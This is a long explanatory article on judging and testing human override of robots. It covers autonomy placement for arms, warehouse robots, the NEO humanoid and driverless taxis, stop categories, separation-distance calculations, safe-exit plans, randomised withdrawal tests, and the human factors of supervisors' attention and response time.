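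3. **By what means?** A stop button, a joystick, a spoken command and a suggestion that the software may reject give very different amounts of control.
4. **In what time?** The clock starts at the first sign of trouble and runs until the robot's motion has actually changed.
5. **What happens if nobody responds?** The robot may wait, carry on, or do something designed to be safe.

If a person can substitute another decision in time, the robot is a cobot in the override sense for that decision. If the person can only halt it, the robot is "stop only" for that decision. If the robot acts by itself and nobody can change or halt the action in time, it is fully autonomous for that decision, regardless of how it is marketed.

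Here are the answers for four machines. The first two columns describe typical installations, and the others describe products on sale or in service in 2025 and 2026.

| | Force-limited arm on a fixed program | Warehouse mobile robot | 1X's NEO home humanoid | Waymo driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts without input?** | Yes | Yes | Yes for chores it has learned; no under remote control | Yes |
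| **Who may override?** | The worker beside it | A dispatcher; people nearby can stop it | The remote pilot, or the owner | Nobody, for steering and braking; riders can ask to end the trip |
| **Which decisions?** | Whether to keep moving | Which errand to run, and where | Under remote control, nearly every movement | Where to go, but not how to drive there |
| **By what means?** | Emergency stop | Fleet software; stop button | Headset, phone app, voice | Requests and advice that the car carries out if it can do so safely |
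| **In what time?** | Usually under a second after the press | Seconds | At once during a session, but the owner must first arrange one | Seconds for remote advice |
| **If nobody responds?** | It repeats its program | It carries on, or waits if blocked | An unfamiliar chore waits for a pilot | It carries on, or pulls over |
| **Placement** | Stop only | Cobot in the override sense, for errands | Remotely controlled during sessions; otherwise it depends on the owner | Fully autonomous in moment-to-moment driving |

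The force-limited arm is a cobot in the industry sense, but the worker beside it can only halt it. The arm also makes almost no decisions during the job, so there is little to override.

A warehouse mobile robot, which carries bins or shelves between stations, makes many more decisions but is easier to overrule. It chooses its own route, but a dispatcher can usually cancel its errand or send it elsewhere while it is moving. The dispatcher may be in an office, while someone standing in the aisle may have only the stop button. If the wireless connection drops, nobody can redirect the robot until the connection is restored, so a buyer should find out whether the robot stops or finishes its errand in the meantime.

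### The home humanoid

NEO, a two-legged household robot from the company 1X, needs two entries in the table. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* that NEO would do basic tasks alone from the first day, such as fetching things and opening the door to guests. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, adds that owners can pilot the robot themselves with a phone and a headset.

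During a session with a pilot, NEO is not really a cobot in the override sense, because the pilot is making the decisions and the robot makes few that the pilot could overrule. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, describes an early press test in which NEO was clumsy even with a person in a headset directing every movement. It took over a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher.

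When NEO works alone, the remote pilot is a poor safeguard against accidents. According to Smartmania, 1X's staff can't connect whenever they like. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the pilot in by voice or phone. This protects the household's privacy, but a pilot who has to wait for a session can't react to a sudden accident. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* summarises an interview in which the company's chief executive says that a human operator steps in remotely if the autonomous model fails. The operator can fix a chore that has gone wrong, but could prevent an accident only if they were already connected and watching.

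That leaves the owner to supervise NEO, but 1X gives owners conflicting guidance. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes the company's advice that "users should remain attentive during operation", while the product page invites owners to give NEO a list of chores, schedule them and come back to a cleaner home. An attentive owner can supervise the robot, but if the owner is out when it starts a scheduled chore and isn't watching through the app, nobody can change what it does.

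1X has set some limits in advance. Smartmania reports that NEO may not cook at first and that owners can mark rooms it must not enter. These restrictions are sensible, but they aren't overrides, because they don't help anyone correct a decision the robot makes inside the permitted rooms.

### The driverless taxi

On the ten-level scale, a human can veto a computer's plan, but none of the levels covers a computer that can veto a human's proposal. Waymo's letter describes such a system. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote agent. The agent may suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion.

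The agents also can't advise a car until it requests help. Waymo puts the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds", and the cars resolve most of their questions before the answer arrives. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres a second, so the agents' advice could not prevent a collision, and Waymo writes that it isn't meant to. If the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to pull over.

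The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey takes this fallback as evidence that the cars do rely on people. That is fair for finishing a journey, since a car that gets no help may stop at the kerb, but less fair for pulling over, which the car does without guidance.

Waymo's description has some support from an outside audit. The certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the remote programme in 2025 and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that it met the industry's guidance for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving. The claim that the cars refuse unsafe advice looks weaker. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. So the agents have more influence over the cars than the word "advice" suggests. But this still wasn't an override, because the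 car acted on the agent's wrong answer to a question. In an override, the agent would have noticed the bus and made the car wait.

Tesla's and Waymo's driverless taxis belong at different points between human control and full autonomy. Tesla says in its letter that its remote operators may change a vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. They can't connect at will, because software assigns them to cars that need help. Tesla's staff can therefore override a car stuck across a junction, which Waymo's staff mostly can't do. Neither company's remote staff can take over driving at normal road speed.

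### Whether levels mislead

NEO and the taxis support a common objection to levels of autonomy. Autonomy varies with the task and the moment, so any level assigned to a machine will be wrong for much of its working day. Autonomy can also change over months, which puts early assessments out of date. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says that its factory humanoid AIR starts every job under a human operator and typically does the task by itself within a month, with the operator on hand for anything new.

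A robot's autonomy also depends on its surroundings. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that humanoids from the company Figure completed 56% of their household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. Such a robot may be able to make a bed without help in one home but not in another.

Another complaint is that a numbered scale makes full automation look like the goal. 1X does say that NEO will become more autonomous, but its chief executive also told his interviewer that remote control will never disappear, and that he uses NEO to attend meetings at his company while he travels. He pilots the robot because he wants to take part in the meetings himself, not because it is too immature to act alone. A more capable NEO that made its own remarks wouldn't serve that purpose any better.

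These objections defeat the practice of assigning a machine a single level, but they are much weaker against a level that describes one decision at one moment. "This arm acts unless the operator vetoes within five seconds" is precise and checkable even if the same arm needs approval for its next task. When the level varies between tasks, several such statements are needed, and the five questions work equally well for each.

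The drawback is that buyers get a list when they wanted a single word, and someone has to keep the list up to date. The list should include what switches the robot between modes, because a person who is wrong about the current mode may wait for an approval request that never comes. 1X has partly addressed this problem. According to Smartmania, the lights around NEO's ears change colour while a remote pilot is connected, so people in the room can see that a human is steering, but the lights don't show them how to overrule that human.

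## How to check that an override takes effect in time

When a supervisor presses a button, the robot changes course only after the command reaches it, the control system acts on the command, and the arm loses its momentum. Intervention time includes these delays and the seconds the supervisor needs to notice the problem.

### From the button to rest

On a typical factory arm, pressing the emergency stop opens an electrical contact. A safety controller, which works independently of the software that plans the arm's movements, detects the open contact and signals the motor drives to stop. The motors or brakes then slow the joints to a stop, which usually takes longer than all the earlier steps combined. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports that one arm took 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal and a further 0.43 seconds to come to rest.

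A network adds delay to an override. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) divides the total response time into the time to detect a worker, including any processing on a remote server, the time to activate the stop, and the time the robot takes to halt. A phone app that reaches a home robot through a company's servers has similar delays, which vary. An assessor needs the slowest plausible figure, because even if the average delay is 0.1 seconds, one message in a thousand might take two seconds.

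Networks also lose messages. Designers can allow for this by replacing the stop signal with a continuous permission signal, so that the robot moves only while it receives permission. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a hand-held version called an enabling device. A programmer working inside the cell must hold its switch in the middle position, and the robot can't move if they let go or clench it. Over a network, the designer also has to choose how long the robot waits without a signal before stopping. If it waits half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 50 centimetres in that time. If it waits much less, it will stop at every brief interruption in the connection.

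The stop should also bypass any AI model that steers the robot. The Robot Report describes how such a model can stop responding to instructions while the robot's other parts still work.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. As Schneider Electric summarises them, a category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motors, so the stop is uncontrolled. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to slow the machine, but leaves the power on afterwards.

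Which stop category is best depends on the situation. According to *Glossaries*, part of a cobot manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, it keeps to the path. An arm that has just moved a tool between two clamps could therefore hit one of them in a category 0 stop. But a category 0 stop doesn't depend on the motor control, which may have failed. Cutting the power doesn't guarantee a quick halt, since a machine without brakes coasts. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone until the machine has stopped coasting.

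A category 1 stop relies on the motors to brake the arm. On one controller from the robot maker ABB, the power goes off after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. If the motors failed to slow an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and nothing monitored the braking, the arm could travel about a metre before the power went off. So an assessor should find out whether the safety controller checks that the arm is slowing or only waits for the second to pass.

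OSHA classes the monitored stop, which leaves the arm's power on, as category 2. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains that category 2 can't serve as the emergency stop. That makes sense, because motors with power can still move.

### Danger, fault and withdrawn permission

A person triggers an emergency stop after seeing a danger, whereas a protective stop needs no human decision. *Robot stopping functions*, from an ABB safety manual, calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires both kinds of stop, independent of each other, and both must halt every hazardous function in the cell. Stopping only the arm would do little to protect someone whose sleeve is caught in a moving conveyor.

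Sometimes a supervisor wants to stop a robot even though nobody is in danger and nothing is broken. Suppose an arm is pouring resin into moulds when the quality department finds that the batch is contaminated. The arm is working properly, but it no longer has permission to pour. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) separates withdrawn authority from faults and hazards, and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised.

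A supervisor who withdraws the permission is overriding the robot. If a work permit expires at six o'clock, the robot may receive the same signal, but no human has made a decision at that moment.

The closest thing in the robot standards is the normal stop, which halts a machine when nothing is wrong. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists it beside the emergency and protective stops in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition calls for a safety function for the normal stop, which European machinery law already required machines to have. *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition, also matches a separate clause to the law's "operational stop", a pause with the power still on. These provisions make stopping more dependable, but they don't determine what the arm should do with a jug of contaminated resin.

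### Turning delay into distance

Speed and separation monitoring, the technique that keeps a moving arm and a walking person apart, offers a precise way to check whether a stop comes soon enough. It converts every delay into a distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

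S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. If the person comes closer than this while the arm is moving at the assumed speed, the arm may not stop before they collide. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

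| Term | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor registers it | 0.20 m, together with Z_d and Z_r |
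| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Included in the 0.20 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | Included in the 0.20 m |
| **S_p** | **Distance needed** | **1.09 m** |

More than half the distance comes from the person's own walking. Halving the arm's speed would reduce the total to about 0.69 metres if the arm brakes just as hard, mainly because it would stop sooner and leave the person less time to walk. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is the standard assumption when nobody measures the person's actual speed.

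Published examples of the required separation distance vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for Universal Robots' small UR3 arm, moving at 0.5 metres per second with a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for the larger UR10e at ten times that speed, excluding the person's position uncertainty and the intrusion distance.

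The second result looks too good because it assumes that the arm goes from 5 metres per second to rest in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm that braked at a constant rate over that time would travel 25 centimetres. Each input is plausible on its own, but together they can hardly describe the same stop. An assessor should therefore measure the stopping time and distance during the same stop, with the real tool and the heaviest load attached.

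The robot's data sheet also leaves out part of the reaction time. Marvel and Norcross (2016) explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that external observer systems do the monitoring, so their delay depends on what the integrator installed. For this reason, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* counts the sensor's delay separately from the control system's. Microsoft's rules allow a pressure-sensitive floor mat almost 0.1 seconds to respond. A mat that slow would use up the example's whole reaction time before the controller acted.

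Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With S as the current distance, v_h as the person's speed, a as the arm's braking deceleration, T_r as the reaction time, and all the margins gathered into C, it becomes

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − aT_r − v_h.

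In the example, a is about 3.3 metres per second squared. An arm 0.8 metres from the walker may then move at 0.65 metres per second, but it must have stopped by the time they are 0.36 metres apart.

Adjusting the speed like this saves time, because the arm doesn't have to move slowly all the time in case somebody comes near. But it depends on sensors that detect people reliably. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses trained neural networks to locate people, and the arm would speed up if the networks missed someone. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance for objects that aren't human, such as transport vehicles, and tested thermal cameras for telling them apart. Clothing weakens the heat signal, though, so the system could misclassify a heavily clothed worker as a vehicle, which would be dangerous. They also mention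 a sensing skin that detects obstacles only 2 to 5 centimetres away. A walking person covers 16 centimetres in the example's reaction time alone, so such a skin can't replace a scanner.

### What a human can override in time

Without a scanner, a supervisor would have to notice the approaching person and press the button. If that takes 1.8 seconds, the person and the arm close the gap by another (1.6 + 1.0) × 1.8 = 4.68 metres before the system begins to react. The distance needed grows from 1.09 to 5.77 metres.

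This is an overestimate for an arm bolted to the floor, because the arm can't keep moving towards anyone beyond its reach. But the person alone would walk 3.52 metres between the first sign of trouble and the arm coming to rest, more than three times the whole distance the automatic stop requires. The 1.8 seconds is only illustrative, and a supervisor who is looking elsewhere could take much longer.

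Fast contact hazards need automatic stops. An installation that relies on a supervisor to keep a moving arm from hitting someone isn't safe, however attentive the supervisor is.

Human override suits decisions that stay open for longer. Suppose the sorting arm from the earlier examples carries a cracked casing for six seconds before dropping it. If a supervisor takes 1.8 seconds to notice the crack and press a button, and another two to choose the scrap bin, about two seconds remain, and the arm needs some of that time to change direction. If a faster arm makes the same journey in three seconds, the supervisor can no longer override it in time, even though the button and software are the same. An assessor can check each decision by subtracting the intervention time from the time left before the decision becomes irreversible.

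The emergency stop can still help against physical danger. A person may see a fraying cable or a badly gripped part long before it causes harm, and scanners don't detect either. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey argues that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. AI-enabled robots respond to many more kinds of input, and Robey thinks they need several layers of protection. Automatic stops cover predicted dangers, and a human can catch some of the others if they develop slowly.

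### When stopping midway is dangerous

Computer scientists call an operation "atomic" if it either completes or leaves no trace. A bank transfer works like this, so a bank can cancel one halfway without losing the money. Gill-Lakhowal points out that physical actions aren't atomic, and that stopping one midway can create its own risks.

An arm that freezes halfway through a pour keeps pouring because the jug is still tilted. An arm that freezes with a load overhead leaves it hanging, and a suction gripper may drop the load if the stop also shuts off the vacuum. Control Design gives the example of a sheet-metal machine, where a hard stop leaves the sheet under tension and may break it.

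The supervisor therefore needs a safe exit for each phase of the task, which is a planned way to end the action from wherever the robot happens to be. To write one, the integrator divides the task at the points where the consequences of freezing change. For the resin arm, the plan might look like this:

| Phase | If the arm froze | Exit when a supervisor withdraws permission | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
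| Moving to the jug, empty | Nothing much would happen | Halt and hold position | 0.5 s |
| Carrying the full jug | The jug would hang over the bench | Set the jug down on the nearest marked tray | 4 s |
| Pouring | Resin would keep running out | Tip the jug upright, then set it down | 1 s until upright, 5 s in all |
| Pressing a lid onto the mould | The resin would set around a crooked lid | Finish pressing, then halt | 2 s |

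The last row needs the most scrutiny because the robot does what it would have done anyway. For those two seconds the supervisor can use only the emergency stop, so the robot is "stop only" for that decision. This may be reasonable for a lid, but an integrator could write "finish, then halt" in every row and call the result a safe exit, so someone other than the integrator should approve the plan.

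An exit also requires the robot to keep moving after it has lost permission for the task, so the plan has to give it limited authority in advance. For example, it may tip the jug upright and put it on a tray, but not start on the next mould. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting who approved the exit and what authority existed throughout the action.

None of these exits should delay an emergency stop, because stopping an arm that has pinned someone matters more than preventing a resin spill. The integrator can make an abrupt stop less harmful by putting a drip tray under the mould and using a gripper with a spring that keeps it closed when the air supply fails. A drip tray may not be enough for molten metal, and the ladle may need a mechanism that turns it upright without power.

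Many factories already have some of these exits. *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?* (Labs, 2024) describes PackML, a standard that gives packaging machines common modes and states so that they can report their status to one another. ISA-88 is a similar standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Gill-Lakhowal notes that either standard may already define exits, but advises checking what they cover. The likely gap is that one state can span several phases. PackML has a state for normal production, and the resin arm could be in it while reaching, carrying and pouring. A single stopping routine for that state might suit the empty gripper but not the tilted jug.

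### Withdrawing permission at random

Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the override by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit plan. Random timing matters because a tester who picks the moment will tend to pick a convenient one, such as the pause between two moulds.

For the resin arm, the tester could fill the jug with water, keep everyone out of reach, and let a random number decide when in the cycle to withdraw permission. An independent camera or motion sensor should record the arm, because the controller's log may show when it issued a command and not when the arm obeyed. For each trial, the tester notes:

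- the phase the arm was in
- the time from the withdrawal until the motion changed
- the time until the exit was complete
- where the jug ended up, and how much water was in it
- whether anything moved again afterwards

The trial passes if all of this agrees with the plan's row for that phase.

Testing the override at random moments in the cycle can miss short phases. If pressing the lid takes half a second of a 20-second cycle, each trial has a 2.5% chance of landing in it. After 40 trials, the chance that none has landed there is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. It would take 119 trials to bring that below 5%. A better method is to run the same number of trials in each phase, at random moments within it.

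The number of trials also limits what a test without a failure can show. If one withdrawal in 20 failed, 59 independent trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. So 59 successes in a row are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but very weak evidence that it is below one in a thousand. That may be enough if the worst outcome is a spilled jug. If a failure could injure someone, the safety controller should provide the protection, not the exit plan.

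The tester should also press the emergency stop while the arm is carrying out an exit. In another test, the tester should restore permission halfway through the exit, because a robot that resumes pouring from a half-empty jug may overfill or underfill the mould. Cutting the network connection at random moments shows whether the robot treats a lost connection as a withdrawal of permission.

To check the separation distance, the tester measures how far the arm is from a test object when the arm stops. StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* lists an American technical report on methods for this as under development, so an assessor may have to ask how an integrator measured the distance as well as what the results were.

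### How the check fails

A robot can pass a test and still fail to stop in time later, because the test measured the wrong thing or the installation changed. OSHA describes an accident in which the stop worked but the robot could restart without a person confirming it, a hazard that an ordinary stopping test would have missed. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker.

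| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The tester stops the clock at the controller's "stopped" message | Video shows the arm still moving after that time |
| The test reports only the average network delay | A few trials in the log take far longer than the rest |
| The brakes wear, or someone fits a heavier tool | The arm stops later and further along than at installation |
| Someone changes the safety settings | The settings' checksum, a short code calculated from them, no longer matches the recorded one |
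| The stop input works in only one operating mode | The arm halts in automatic mode but ignores the same signal in manual |
| The stop reaches the arm but not the other machinery | The conveyor keeps feeding parts, or the gripper opens |
| The stop command passes through the AI model | The arm ignores the command when the tester freezes the model |
| The exit plan omits a phase | The arm does something that matches no row of the plan |
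| The robot restarts by itself | It moves when a sensor clears or the connection returns, without anyone pressing a button |

An override can be designed to work only in certain modes. On the ABB controller with the one-second delay, the Automatic Stop input works only in automatic mode. A technician who has tested it in that mode could walk into the cell in manual mode and expect protection that isn't active.

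Worn brakes are harder to notice, because the arm still stops. If the stopping time in the worked example rose from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the arm would travel 0.25 metres while braking, and the person would walk further in that time. The distance needed would grow from 1.09 to 1.51 metres, but the scanner would still trigger at 1.09 metres.

OSHA advises employers to check stopping performance and safety distances periodically, and to compare checksums for a quick sign of whether the settings have changed. A matching checksum doesn't reveal a worn brake or a new tool, so it can't replace measuring a stop. It also makes sense to repeat the withdrawal test after any change to the tool, load, program or network, since each can lengthen a delay or add a phase with no exit.

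## How to judge whether the supervisor can use the override

A tester who withdraws permission at random moments is already watching for the arm to react. On an ordinary shift, the supervisor gets no warning of a fault, and the robot may have run for months without one. The supervisor has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong, decide to act and remember how to use the override. These steps can easily take longer than the robot takes to brake, and the time they take varies far more from day to day. An assessor should therefore treat the human as the part of the override most likely to fail.

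### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human's job harder, with examples mainly from process plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and people get worse at both when the machine is reliable.

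Operators lose the skill to take over because they rarely use it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also need a feel for the current state of the process, and Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the process is already behaving strangely.

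Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Keeping a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

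A worker who used to sort casings by hand knows what a hairline crack looks like, but the next person to supervise the sorting arm may never have sorted one. Bainbridge reported a similar concern, that automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, even though an owner might see the arm's reliability as a reason to cut it.

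Pressing a stop button takes almost no skill, so lost skill matters less for a stop than for steering an arm out of a tight space. Inattention affects both, because a supervisor has to notice a fault before responding to it.

### What complacency looks like

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it usually works, and automation bias, which means following a machine's advice without weighing other evidence. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. So a supervisor who also packs boxes will tend to neglect the robot, while one who only watches it will reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention.

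Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, measured a similar effect in quality control. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked. One group worked alone. The other received the boards after a robot arm had apparently inspected them and marked the defects. The robot marked every defect correctly in the first 240 images, then missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

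Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. The people working after the robot still missed about twice as many of the five defects as the other group, and an employer tracking their mouse movements would have seen nothing wrong. The robot had correctly marked the other 19 defects in those last images, so this doesn't make the arrangement a bad one. But a human check after a robot adds less protection than an employer would expect from how well people inspect boards alone.

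### How long people need to take over

Most measurements of how quickly people resume control come from automated driving, where inattention is a familiar danger, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Researchers usually measure the time from when the car signals the driver to take over, or when the hazard appears, until the driver begins to steer or brake.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task, or when the car gave no alert or only a visual one. Age made no consistent difference. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time.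 The reduction for head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, is 14.8%.

An average response time is a poor basis for a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more between people in conditions where the average was slower. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions come from the unusually slow responses. If a factory's supervisors respond in two seconds on average, an assessor should allow considerably more than that. Martens and Zhang also point out that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over but not how well they then drove.

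The findings about what helps people react probably carry over to factories, because they concern attention more than cars. A supervisor who is reading a handheld scanner will be slower to react, and a sound or vibration can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. The reaction times don't carry over, because a driver sits at the controls of one car and knows where the brake is, whereas a factory supervisor may be ten metres from the button and may first have to work out which arm triggered the alarm. People in an experiment also expect something to happen within the hour. The supervisor's task can be easier in one respect, because many arms can simply stop, while a driver has to keep controlling a moving car.

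### Supervising one robot, then several

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people choose to correct a robot. Their 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four sets of tunnels and could step in once in each set by choosing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

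Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and when they did, the robot didn't cover significantly more ground than it did alone. People with more experience gave the robot time to free itself and got better results. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the most experienced group's 6.8, while the intermediate group rated theirs at only 4.2. These figures are rough, because only 19 people answered the confidence question and five counted as experienced. They still suggest that an assessor shouldn't treat a supervisor's confidence as evidence of competence.

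In one of the four scenarios, the robot kept moving but late in the mission chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. A mistake is harder to spot when the robot keeps moving smoothly than when it stops. Similarly, an arm dropping a cracked casing into the bin for good parts moves exactly as it would with a sound one.

Supervising more robots raises workload and can reduce the supervisor's awareness of the situation, according to evidence cited in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey. *Designing for gender, age & proficiency* (Roy, Peretz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people controlled two robots about as well as one but made many more errors with four or more. The number a person can handle depends on how often the robots need help, so four isn't a general limit.

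Even a supervisor with plenty of spare time can be busy at the wrong moment. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives measurements of how much human help one robot needed while learning several tasks. In a test-tube task, the operator intervened for 42 seconds in 1,365, or 3.1% of the time. Ten such robots would occupy one operator for an average of 31% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But suppose the robots get into difficulty independently of each other. When one of them needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine already does is

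1 − (1 − 0.031)⁹ ≈ 25%.

The operator would therefore already be busy when about one in four calls came in. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts, could make several robots call at once. The survey describes a method for directing a supervisor's attention to the robots that need it most, but the method assumes that people can switch between robots instantly.

Sudden increases in the number of robots also cause problems. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Changing the number by two or four between clips had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight or twelve. After small reductions, they tended to report a higher workload than when the number had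 stayed the same. A computer could easily detect a missing drone, so the task measures only how much people can keep track of. The results still give a factory reason to be careful when a supervisor takes over an absent colleague's robots mid-shift.

### When nobody nearby knows how to stop the robot

In 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a malfunctioning robot. According to IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago*, he reportedly leapt over a chain barrier and accidentally switched the robot on, and its arm killed him. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. A quick stop might not have saved him. But the people closest to a robot are often not its supervisors, so if a factory trains only supervisors, the workers nearby may not know how to stop the robot in an emergency. In 1984 NIOSH,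 the US government's institute for workplace safety research, recommended training workers to use the emergency stop and giving them refresher courses.

Sometimes nobody is watching the robot. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) describes a robot arm that killed a worker at a US car plant in 1979 and kept working for another 30 minutes before anyone found him. Layne also identified 41 later deaths. Maintenance is mentioned in the records of 24 of them, often to clear a jam, clean a sensor or find a fault. In such cases the person in danger may be the one who would otherwise press the stop. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes a warehouse worker who in 2015 apparently pulled a piece of plastic off a driverless forklift without first pressing its emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift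 restarted by itself and its forks crushed him.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers file with OSHA. Of these, 54 involved fixed robots and mainly caused finger amputations or fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

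An assessor can learn from these reports where guards are needed, but very little about overrides. They cover only injuries, so they can't show how often somebody pressed the stop in time. They also don't count the hours people spent near robots, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them alone. A brief account of an accident may omit whether anyone saw the danger coming, tried to stop the robot, or was busy with another one. Sanders and colleagues asked for more structured and detailed accounts. The cases are also hard to find because the standard US injury codes have no separate category for robots, a gap NIOSH had already described to Claims Journal (2019).

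Compensation claims cover milder injuries too. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 robot-related claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers classed about three-quarters of the claims as involving arms in "collaborative applications", but they included ordinary assembly, material handling and welding in that category, and had only one to three sentences describing each case. The figure therefore doesn't show that cobots in the industry sense caused most of the injuries.

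### Pressure not to press stop

A supervisor who sees a problem and knows where the button is may still hesitate. Suppose a stop costs $500 in lost output and the accident it might prevent would cost $50,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. A supervisor who stops the arm at a 1% risk is making a reasonable decision, but about 99 in 100 such stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the manager demands an explanation for each one, supervisors will learn to wait until they are sure, which may be too late. If the accident could injure someone, supervisors should stop at a much lower risk.

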